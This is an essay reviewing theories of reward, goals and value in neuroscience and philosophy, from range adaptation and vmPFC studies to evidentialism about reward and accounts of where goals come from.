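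A rival theory, range adaptation, explains this without goals by proposing that the brain rescales each outcome between the worst and best available. The two theories differ about outcomes in the middle. If the possibilities are $0, $5 and $10, range adaptation gives $5 a reward of 0.5, halfway between the others. The goal model gives it 0.25, because $5 fails to reach the goal, just as $0 does. Across seven studies, including a new experiment with a replication, the goal model explained people's choices at least as well as range adaptation did. That supports the idea that goals contribute to reward, but both theories still assume that money is rewarding in the first place.

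*Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* (Eleanor Holton and colleagues, 2024) separated goals from rewards by testing whether people stay with a goal when an alternative would be better. Volunteers worked towards a goal in small steps and could give up their progress at any time to switch. They tended to persist for too long, and while pursuing one goal they became less sensitive to how good the alternatives were. Among 30 people who had brain scans, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex predicted who would be most committed. Among 26 patients with brain damage, those with damage in this region were less committed to their goals and did better at the task as a result.

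The healthy volunteers did not behave like players who cared only about the payoff, so this study avoids the main weakness of the zoo experiment. The patients also provide causal evidence that brain scans cannot. But the researchers attribute the persistence mainly to attention. People may stick to a goal because they stop noticing anything else, not because each step towards it is rewarding.

### One scale of value or several?

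Choosing between a restaurant meal and a theatre ticket seems to require the brain to compare them on a single scale. Many researchers believe that the brain has such a common currency for value, and Cabanac suggested that it is pleasure. (In this debate, "value" usually means how much an item is worth to someone, not a learned estimate of future reward.) Juechems and Summerfield argue instead that the brain represents each kind of asset along its own dimension, and that people decide according to whichever need is greatest.

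There is good evidence that the brain has a common signal for the value of different rewards. The review *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks* describes a meta-analysis that looked at each type of reward separately, including food and money. Only the ventromedial prefrontal cortex responded to the value of every type. *Four core properties of the human brain valuation system* (2020) reports recordings from electrodes inside patients' brains. Signals in this region and a neighbouring one reflected how much the patients valued various categories of items, even when they were busy with something else.

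As evidence for separate dimensions, Juechems and Summerfield cite an early conditioning study in which a cue that had predicted both food and water became more valuable than a cue that had predicted only one. They also note that someone who can't decide between a £10 bottle of wine and a £20 one will often choose the £20 bottle if the shop also sells one for £40. They suggest that shoppers want both high quality and a low price, so they compromise on an option that does reasonably well on both.

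But a fixed setpoint can't explain this change. The distance from the shopper's ideal to each of the first two bottles stays the same whatever else is on the shelf, so their ranking should stay the same too. The £40 bottle would have to move the setpoint, for example by making the shopper expect higher quality. The theory allows setpoints to adjust to the options a person has seen, but this flexibility makes it harder to test.

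The disagreement is also smaller than it looks, because Juechems and Summerfield's theory has both separate dimensions for needs and a common currency for reward. Their equations combine the distances on all dimensions into one distance, and the reward signal is the change in that distance. *Neural Dynamics of Adaptive Value Computation in the Human Brain*, a thesis from the California Institute of Technology, found a similar arrangement when people's goals shifted. Visual areas represented an item's features in the same way whatever the goal, and parts of the prefrontal cortex adjusted those features to the current goal. Another frontal region then combined them into one signal of the item's worth.

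Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, go further and deny that any universal scale exists. They argue that people can compare two things only with respect to a more specific "covering value", which may depend on the person's goals or current state. A meal and a theatre ticket might be comparable as ways to celebrate a birthday but not in general. If this is right, adding up the distances on every dimension would be a mistake, because the dimensions share no common scale.

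### Choosing without computing value

People may often avoid the problem of comparing different things by not calculating what they are worth. Hayden and Niv argue in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* that this is the normal way to choose. A thirsty person offered an orange or a car takes the orange, and a person who has to get somewhere takes the car. Neither needs to know how many oranges a car is worth. When options are more alike, people can use shortcuts, such as comparing flats by rent first and considering the area only if the rents are similar.

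A group can also choose well without any member working out the full value of each option. A honey bee swarm sends scouts to inspect possible homes, which differ in about 20 ways that matter, such as size and safety from predators. Each scout checks only three or four of these, and not very accurately. If the site seems good enough, she advertises it, and scouts compete to recruit supporters for their sites until one site wins. Hayden and Niv note that similar competition between options may take place among neurons.

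Hayden and Niv also doubt that brain recordings have revealed a common currency. In an experiment on monkeys, neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. This looks more like a preference between two options than a fixed value for each. Neurons that seem to signal value might also be signalling attention or which reward is coming. They propose a stricter test. If neurons encode value on a true scale, two offers of 0.05 ml of juice together should produce the same activity as one offer of 0.1 ml. They knew of no experiment that had tried this.

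They suggest that the brain often learns directly what to do, instead of learning the value of each action. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. An algorithm that learns this way may end up with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0 to take them. It always takes the third action, which is one of the two best, but it keeps no record that the fourth is equally good or that the second is better than the first.

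Stefano Palminteri and colleagues reported an odd result in 2015. People learned which of two options was more likely to win them something and, in a separate situation, which of two others was less likely to lose them something. When they later had to choose between the worse winning option and the better losing one, they tended to choose the losing one. This could be because they had learned only which option to choose in each pair, which would have left them more inclined to choose the better losing option. Molinaro and Collins's model offers a different explanation, that avoiding a loss would have met people's goal in one situation, while failing to win would have missed it in the other.

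Sripada (2026) still defends the common-currency view in *The Case for Value as a Common Currency in Decision-Making*. The paper takes seriously the objections that some routes to action bypass value and that different psychological systems share no currency, but argues that the evidence for a common scale is impressive. Differences between people may explain some of the conflict. In *Neural reward system reflects individual value comparison strategy in cost-benefit decisions*, Le Houcq Corbi and Soutschek (2024) found that some people were best described as comparing options feature by feature and others as comparing overall values. Activity in each person's striatum matched their own strategy, and a drug that blocks dopamine weakened their reliance on that strategy.

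Even if Hayden and Niv are right about how people choose, their alternative still needs a reward signal. An algorithm that learns directly what to do doesn't have to store how much juice each action brought, but while it is learning, something has to register that three drops are better than two.

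## If reward depends on goals, where do the goals come from?

A student who wants to become a lawyer may find good exam results rewarding because they bring her closer to a legal career, but that doesn't explain why she wants to be a lawyer rather than a nurse. In ordinary learning theory, she chose the goal that promised the most reward. But if reward is progress towards a goal, she can't choose her first goal that way, because nothing is rewarding until she has one. Juechems and Summerfield concede that in their theory the usual explanation "becomes circular". They see little difficulty with hunger and thirst, whose setpoints are presumably innate, but nobody is born wanting to practise law or climb a mountain.

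They suggest that people may work out goals as ways to meet simpler needs, pick them up from friends and advertising, or choose them partly arbitrarily, in ways connected to their sense of who they are. They don't test these suggestions, and they admit that "we do not know how goals are computed".

Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, treat choosing a goal like any other choice between options of different value. They accept that the theory "can become somewhat circular", since goals also affect what people value, but suggest that this might help to explain habits and addiction. For example, someone training for a marathon may come to find long runs rewarding and so enter another marathon. This feedback can keep a goal going, but it doesn't explain how the goal began.

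### From hunger to law school

A chain of goals could begin with a bodily need. A person who needs food needs money to buy it, so they might want to become a lawyer, and therefore to get into law school and do well in exams. Each goal serves the one before it, and the first comes from an innate setpoint, so the explanation is not circular.

But this makes every later goal only a means. If the student inherited a fortune, she should lose interest in law, and not everyone would. *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control* gives the example of going to a fancy restaurant, a goal that has some connection with hunger but that people can pursue when they aren't hungry, so something must allow a goal to persist after the need it came from is gone.

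*On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) reviews experiments on how people and animals acquire new "ends", meaning outcomes that are valuable in themselves. Rigoli avoids the word "goal" because it is ambiguous. For example, volunteers who follow an experimenter's instructions have a goal, but they may pursue it only to feel capable or to please the experimenter.

Rigoli's main evidence is an experiment that Parkinson and colleagues published in 2005. Rats first learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The researchers then made the sugar water unappealing by pairing it with a chemical that made the rats ill. Finally, they gave the rats a lever that produced only the cue. The rats pressed it, although they would have had no reason to if they valued the cue only as a sign of sugar water. Rigoli concludes that the cue had become an end in itself.

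The temporal-difference rule can explain this result without assuming the rats have a new goal. It stores the cue's value as a number, and making the rat ill doesn't change that number. Suppose the cue's value is 1. The first press that produces the cue then gives a prediction error of about 1, which is enough to reinforce pressing. No sugar water follows, so with a learning rate of 0.5 the cue's value falls to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125. On this account, the rats were acting on an outdated estimate and would eventually stop pressing.

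Rigoli reports that cues lose their power to motivate when no reward ever follows them. He thinks a related objection, that stored values can't by definition belong to the reward function, is too strict. He argues that anyone who accepts that animals can learn new rewards should be open to stored values becoming rewards. This dispute is partly about words. Persistence is a better test, because people can stay devoted to a cause for decades after it last brought them any other benefit. Rigoli cites evidence that people acquire most of their ethical values in childhood and adolescence and largely keep them. He also notes that a faded conditioned response can return in a new place or after some time, but researchers have yet to test whether acquired ends do the same.

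A legal career is also a much more abstract goal than a light. Rigoli's account of how an abstract goal might form is speculative, and no experiment has tested it. Suppose people approve of someone for attending religious services, wearing traditional clothes and deferring to his parents, and he comes to value each of these. His brain might then infer that all three show respect for tradition, and he might go on to pursue that in situations where nobody has ever rewarded him.

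### Goals borrowed from other people

The student may want to be a lawyer because her friends do. Molinaro and Collins suggest that other people's choices are a convenient guide to which goals are attainable and worth the effort. They cite "goal contagion", in which people who see someone pursue a goal start to pursue it too.

Rigoli points out that most of this evidence doesn't show people acquiring a new goal. In a 2004 study, reading about someone trying to earn money made people work harder for money, but only if they were already interested in it. The story seems to have reminded them of a goal they already had. A later meta-analysis found the evidence for goal contagion inconclusive.

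In another experiment, volunteers chose between small sums soon and larger sums later. They then made the same kind of choice for a partner, learning after each one what the partner would have preferred. When they chose for themselves again, their preferences had moved towards the partner's. But the feedback may have felt like approval or disapproval, in which case an existing social reward caused the shift.

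The evidence Rigoli finds most convincing comes from children aged three to five. At first, giving them a plastic disc for each correct answer didn't improve their performance. The children then watched other children receive discs, without seeing what those children had done to earn them. After that, the discs did improve their performance. Nobody had paired the discs with food, money or praise, so Rigoli concludes that the children had adopted the goal they thought the others were pursuing. This is suggestive, but the children may have wanted the discs because they wanted to be like the others. If fitting in is rewarding from birth, the discs were still a means to a reward the children already had.

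Copying can explain how a goal spreads through a school or a profession, but not how it started, because somebody had to want it before anyone could copy it. Copying also doesn't explain why people take up a few of the goals they see others pursue and ignore the rest.

### Goals that nobody needs

Some goals have no obvious source. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) mention Gareth Wild, who set out to park in every space in one grocery store's car park. To study how people invent such goals, they showed volunteers a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys and asked each to make up a single-player game, collecting 98 games in total.

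The researchers then rewrote each game as a short computer program that takes a record of what a player did and returns a score. A simple one might give a point whenever the player throws a ball into the bin. In a more elaborate game, the player had to throw a block from the rug onto the desk without stepping off the rug or breaking anything on the desk. Each program is in effect a reward function that a volunteer made up.

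The volunteers built their games mostly from common parts. The researchers counted 126 different structures in the programs, ignoring which objects were involved. The five most common made up almost half of all uses, while 63 appeared only once. The games also reflected common sense about objects. People threw balls and stacked blocks, a few threw blocks, and nobody tried to stack balls.

Davidson and colleagues used these games to build a program that invents new ones. It learned to tell the volunteers' games from versions with randomly altered parts, then repeatedly varied games and kept the ones it scored as most human-like. A second group of 100 people rated the results. When a generated game was of the same broad type as one of the volunteers' games, the raters gave the two similar scores for fun, creativity and human likeness. They found games of new types harder to understand and less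 fun. Some of these combined sensible parts that had no obvious connection, such as throwing golf balls and placing blocks.

This shows how a mind could produce endless new goals from a limited stock of parts, without a separate reward for each. It doesn't explain why anyone would care about the score. The program kept games that resembled the human ones in its training data, so it relied on human taste in goals. The volunteers invented games because the researchers asked them to.

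*In praise of folly* (Chu, Tenenbaum and Schulz, 2024) suggests why a taste for pointless goals might be useful. Even a foolish goal gives a person something definite to plan around and test ideas against, and the ideas can be valuable after the goal is forgotten. For example, someone who wants to park in every space in a car park has to find a way to keep track of them, and might use the same method for something more important. If inventing goals is often useful in this way, evolution could have made it rewarding, much as it may have made curiosity rewarding.

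An innate reward for reaching whatever goals people adopt would break the circle between rewards and goals, and the choice of goal could be partly arbitrary. But this reward can't be the whole explanation, because it would favour the easiest goals. For example, a person could get it all day by deciding to blink and then blinking.

In the experiments described in *Not Playing by the Rules*, children took on unnecessary costs when doing easy tasks in play. A general liking for challenge may not explain this, since few children would walk twice as far to the school bus for fun. The paper suggests that they may instead enjoy choosing the costs for themselves. If so, the pleasure of choosing also needs an explanation, and the obvious one is that it is innate. A theory that derives reward from goals would then depend on a built-in reward.

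### Two jobs for one signal

The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) thinks the difficulty arises because theorists expect reward to be both a teaching signal simple enough for an innate mechanism to produce and the thing the agent is ultimately trying to get. It is hard to find anything in people that is both. *Evidentialism about Reward* calls this "the puzzle of reward".

He calls one common answer nativism, the view that rewards are innate signals set off by such things as high-calorie food, sex and bodily harm. Such signals are good for teaching because they are simple and stable, but nativism explains poorly what people are after. It implies that science and love are worth pursuing only for the food, sex and safety they bring. Philosophers have long made a similar objection to psychological hedonism, the view that people ultimately want only their own pleasure.

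Nativism also seems to imply that we should wirehead, which means triggering the reward signal directly instead of pursuing the outcomes it normally accompanies. If the signal is what matters, the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that triggers it. But people regard behaviour like this, such as compulsively scrolling through bad news, as a problem, and can sometimes resist it when they reflect on what they're doing.

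A nativist can reply that if companionship is innately rewarding, love need not be a means to food. A nativist can also reply that a learner doesn't have to aim at the signal that trains it. A mouse that has learned to look for cheese has cheese as its goal, and may not know that it has a reward signal. This second reply works as long as the mouse never finds the button that triggers the signal directly. Olds's rats found one, and they stimulated themselves until they nearly starved. Nativism can explain the rats more easily than it can explain a person who understands what the button does and refuses to press it.

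The rival answer is the goal-based view, which de Font-Reaulx attributes to Juechems and Summerfield and to Molinaro and Collins. On this view, reward is the achievement of terminal goals, which are things people want for their own sake, such as their children's well-being or the proof of a theorem. This fits the second job well, because people say they are after these things. But people have to acquire such goals, presumably by learning, and learning needs a target that determines what counts as success. Terminal goals were supposed to be that target, so this is the circle again in a more general form. It resembles Sripada's argument that learning can't supply its own standard. De Font-Reaulx adds that proving a theorem and tasting sugar play such different parts in the mind that it would be surprising if one theory of reward covered both.

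### Reward as evidence

In his solution, evidentialism, the mind learns from reward signals, which are innate and simple, but it is trying to get a hidden quantity that he calls "basic value". Reward signals are evidence about basic value.

He compares this with seeing how far away something is. An object produces a pattern of signals in the retina, and the brain uses them to estimate the distance. The estimate is about the distance, not about the retina. In the same way, a piece of cheese produces a reward signal, and the mouse's brain uses it to estimate how good the cheese is. (Schultz's phrase "reward retina" was about where in the brain reward signals begin. De Font-Reaulx's comparison is about what the signals are for.)

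This avoids the circle because people never have to acquire a new terminal goal. The student who decides to study law has changed her estimate of how much basic value a legal career would bring, but her terminal goal is the same. People can also revise their estimates by reasoning. Somebody who wants a doughnut and then reads that it contains 600 calories may want it less, even without a new reward signal.

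Wireheading loses its appeal too. Pressing the button would be like painting a realistic tunnel on a wall in the hope of driving through it. An example with invented numbers shows how the reasoning might go. Suppose that someone thinks a new activity is as likely to be good as bad, and that good activities produce a rush of pleasure 80% of the time and bad ones 20% of the time. If she feels a rush, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the activity is good:

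$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8$$

Now suppose she has taken a drug that always produces a rush. Both 0.8 and 0.2 become 1, and the answer is 0.5. She learns nothing from the rush, so if she cares about doing good activities, she has no reason to take the drug again.

In the formal version, a hidden parameter θ determines the basic value *u* of each step the agent takes. The agent never observes θ. It receives a signal *o* after each step and uses it to update its beliefs about θ. de Font-Reaulx also shows that an agent can do without Bayes' rule and simply put *o* in place of *r* in the temporal-difference rule. Under standard technical assumptions, the agent's values become correct if the signal equals the basic value on average:

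$$E[\,o \mid s, a, s'\,] = u_{\theta}(s, a, s')$$

Here *s* is the situation the agent was in, *a* is what it did, and *s*′ is the situation that followed. The signal can be noisy as long as the errors cancel out on average. For example, if eating an apple has a basic value of 1 and produces signals of 0.7, 1.2 and 1.1, their average is still 1.

Learning fails when the errors in the signal all go in the same direction. De Font-Reaulx's example is an agent whose basic value is healthy eating but whose signal responds to sugar. If a slice of cake has a basic value of −0.5 but always gives a signal of 1, the agent's estimate will settle at 1, and eating more cake will only make the agent more confident in it. To discover the mistake, the agent needs another source of information, such as a stomach ache or a doctor.

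The same weakness limits evidentialism's account of wireheading. An agent that uses only the temporal-difference rule cannot discount a signal because of its source, so it would learn to press the button whether or not the signal was supposed to be evidence. Only an agent that understands the source of the signal is safe. That may be about right for people, who can crave a drug while believing that it does them no good. De Font-Reaulx argues that a rational evidentialist AI would not wirehead, because doing so would mean deliberately misleading itself about its own target. To be rational in this sense, the machine would have to recognise that the signal was misleading.

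Evidentialism also assumes that reward signals are innate. But experiments suggest that adopting a goal can make an arbitrary picture set off reward-like responses. If so, some of the evidence for a goal comes from having adopted it. A student who decides on law and then enjoys her first success in a mock trial may take this as a sign that she chose well, although she might have enjoyed a success in nursing just as much. An evidentialist could reply that she should allow for this, just as she should allow for the drug. But it is much harder to notice that a goal is affecting your feelings than that you have taken a drug.

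### Ant larvae and Harry Potter

Two essays on an online forum arrived at a similar idea. *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* starts from a common kind of remark, in which people say that they thought they wanted something until they tried it and were disappointed. People who talk like this seem to have beliefs about their own values, and the essay proposes that reward signals are the evidence for those beliefs. ("Values" here means the things a person cares about, not estimates of future reward.)

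The essay uses the example of escamoles, a Mexican dish. The writer eats some, enjoys them and concludes that they are good. Then someone explains that they are ant larvae, and the writer feels disgusted and thinks less of the dish. Someone else says escamoles are very healthy, and the writer's opinion rises without any new pleasure, because the writer already values health. Finally, the writer reflects that people are automatically disgusted by insects in their mouths. The writer would have felt disgusted whether or not escamoles were bad, so the disgust is weak evidence against them, and the writer's opinion rises further. Statisticians call this "explaining away", and the drug example works the same way.

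*Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* argues that these beliefs can be about something real, because a person's values exist in the way a fictional character does. There is no Harry Potter in the world, but people can learn things about him, be wrong about him and predict what he will do. The idea of him is useful because thousands of pages of text are easier to summarise if we assume they describe the same boy. On this account, a person has values to the extent that a single consistent set of preferences compactly summarises their reward signals. The essay accepts that for some people there might be no such summary, in which case beliefs about their values would not be about anything real.

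Readers raised several difficulties. One described a child whose friends have a strict work ethic, and who comes to feel good about doing his duty. With different parents, the same child might have learned to enjoy solving puzzles. His reward signals would fit either upbringing, so it isn't clear which values he was supposed to be discovering. Another reader pointed out that some drug users don't regard the rush as interference. They say they love the drug, and they plan to take it again.

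### Values in the questions people ask

All of these accounts look for values in some quantity, either the reward signal or whatever it is evidence for. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that people's values also lie in how they divide up the possibilities before they choose. She imagines Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish home and later became an atheist. Masha no longer thinks it matters whether she mixes meat and dairy. But when she plans lunch, she still asks "meat or dairy?" rather than "spicy or mild?", and the question affects what she eats.

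In some cases, the division only reflects what an agent values. Suppose that engineers build three robots for a hedge maze. One finds its way out, one trims the hedges, and one clears the paths. The first needs only a floor plan, the second has to represent the height of the hedges, and the third has to represent the weight of the obstacles. In each case the engineers can choose the best representation *c* by working out how well the robot would do with it and subtracting the cost of using it:

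$$\text{value of representation}(c) = U(\pi_c) - C(c)$$

Here π<sub>c</sub> is the plan the robot would make with that representation, *U* is how good the plan is, and *C* is how much computation this takes. The robot starts with a goal and derives the representation from it.

Aronowitz argues that people are different, because their divisions also come from language, culture and personal history. In one experiment, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever they thought a new event had begun. The French speakers marked more new events when a moving person changed direction, which is where French tends to use a new verb and German often doesn't. Reorganising your whole picture of the world whenever your preferences changed would also take a lot of effort, so old divisions can survive for years. She concludes that these old divisions are part of what a person values,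 and that Masha is ambivalent about her old way of life without realising it.

An example from Aronowitz suggests another way for people to acquire goals. Zaid doesn't care about birds but spends a lot of time with his brother, who does. He picks up his brother's habit of noticing which places and objects are good or bad for birds. According to Aronowitz, this gives Zaid some reason to start caring about birds, because it is better for a person's values to be consistent. Nobody has rewarded him for it, and he hasn't chosen it as a means to anything.

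But a way of dividing the world probably doesn't amount to a value. A pest controller can classify buildings by how well they suit rats without being ambivalent about rats. A distinction also doesn't indicate which side is better. Someone who wanted to harm birds would need the same categories as Zaid. Aronowitz isn't sure that her verdict on Zaid is intuitive, and she knows of no experiment on whether people's former values survive in their present categories. Her argument is more convincing about attention. People can't pursue a goal that depends on a distinction they never draw, so the categories they learn limit the goals they can form.

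### Evidence of what?

A retinal signal can mislead about an object's distance because there is a fact about how far away the object is. Evidentialism needs a similar fact about basic value. An obvious suggestion is that some things are good whatever anyone thinks of them, and that reward signals help people find out which.

de Font-Reaulx denies that he is committed to this. He defines basic value by what it does in the mind, where it regulates motivation in proportion to its size. He imagines Kurt, who tries to maximise holiness. We can explain everything Kurt does by referring to his estimates of how holy things are, even if nothing in the world is holy. Whether anything makes such estimates accurate is, he says, "a further question".

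The reply explains Kurt's behaviour better than it accounts for his mistakes. The proof that an agent's values become correct assumes that θ has a true value for them to approach. If there is no holiness, Kurt's signals are neither biased nor unbiased, and a drug that makes everything seem holy doesn't mislead him about anything. Kurt might still refuse the drug because he assumes that feelings caused by drugs are no guide to holiness. But then his assumptions about what counts as evidence explain much of what terminal goals explained in the other theory, and we would have to ask where he got them.

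People don't treat fitness as their target, even though reward signals presumably evolved because of it and could therefore be understood as representing facts about it. Someone may want cake less after learning that it is less healthy than it tastes, but she is unlikely to value a friend less after learning that the friendship won't increase the number of her descendants.

The forum essays give a more definite answer, which is that values are whatever best summarises the reward signals. This can produce sensible results. One reader suggested that the rats that hate strong salt until they lack sodium value a stable body throughout. A defender of the essay agreed that this would be correct if a single valuation summarised both reactions better than two. But the result for sugar is odd. Cake has tasted good to most people all their lives, so a good summary of their signals would include a love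 of sweet things, and the signals wouldn't be misleading. Drugs raise a similar problem. The essay counts a single rush as interference, but counts lasting bodily changes, such as ageing and pregnancy, as real changes in values. After 20 years of addiction, the drug may account for a large share of a person's reward signals, and it is hard to see why that wouldn't count as a real change too.

Philosophers also disagree about whether the feelings involved are evidence. Carruthers (2023) contrasts two theories of valence. Evaluativists, including Carruthers himself, hold that a pleasant feeling represents something as good without using concepts, which fits well with evidentialism. Imperativists hold that the feeling is more like a command, such as "more of this", which can be wise or foolish but not true or false. If the imperativists are right about reward signals, people can still learn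 from the signals what they will feel driven to seek, but the signals don't represent those things as good.
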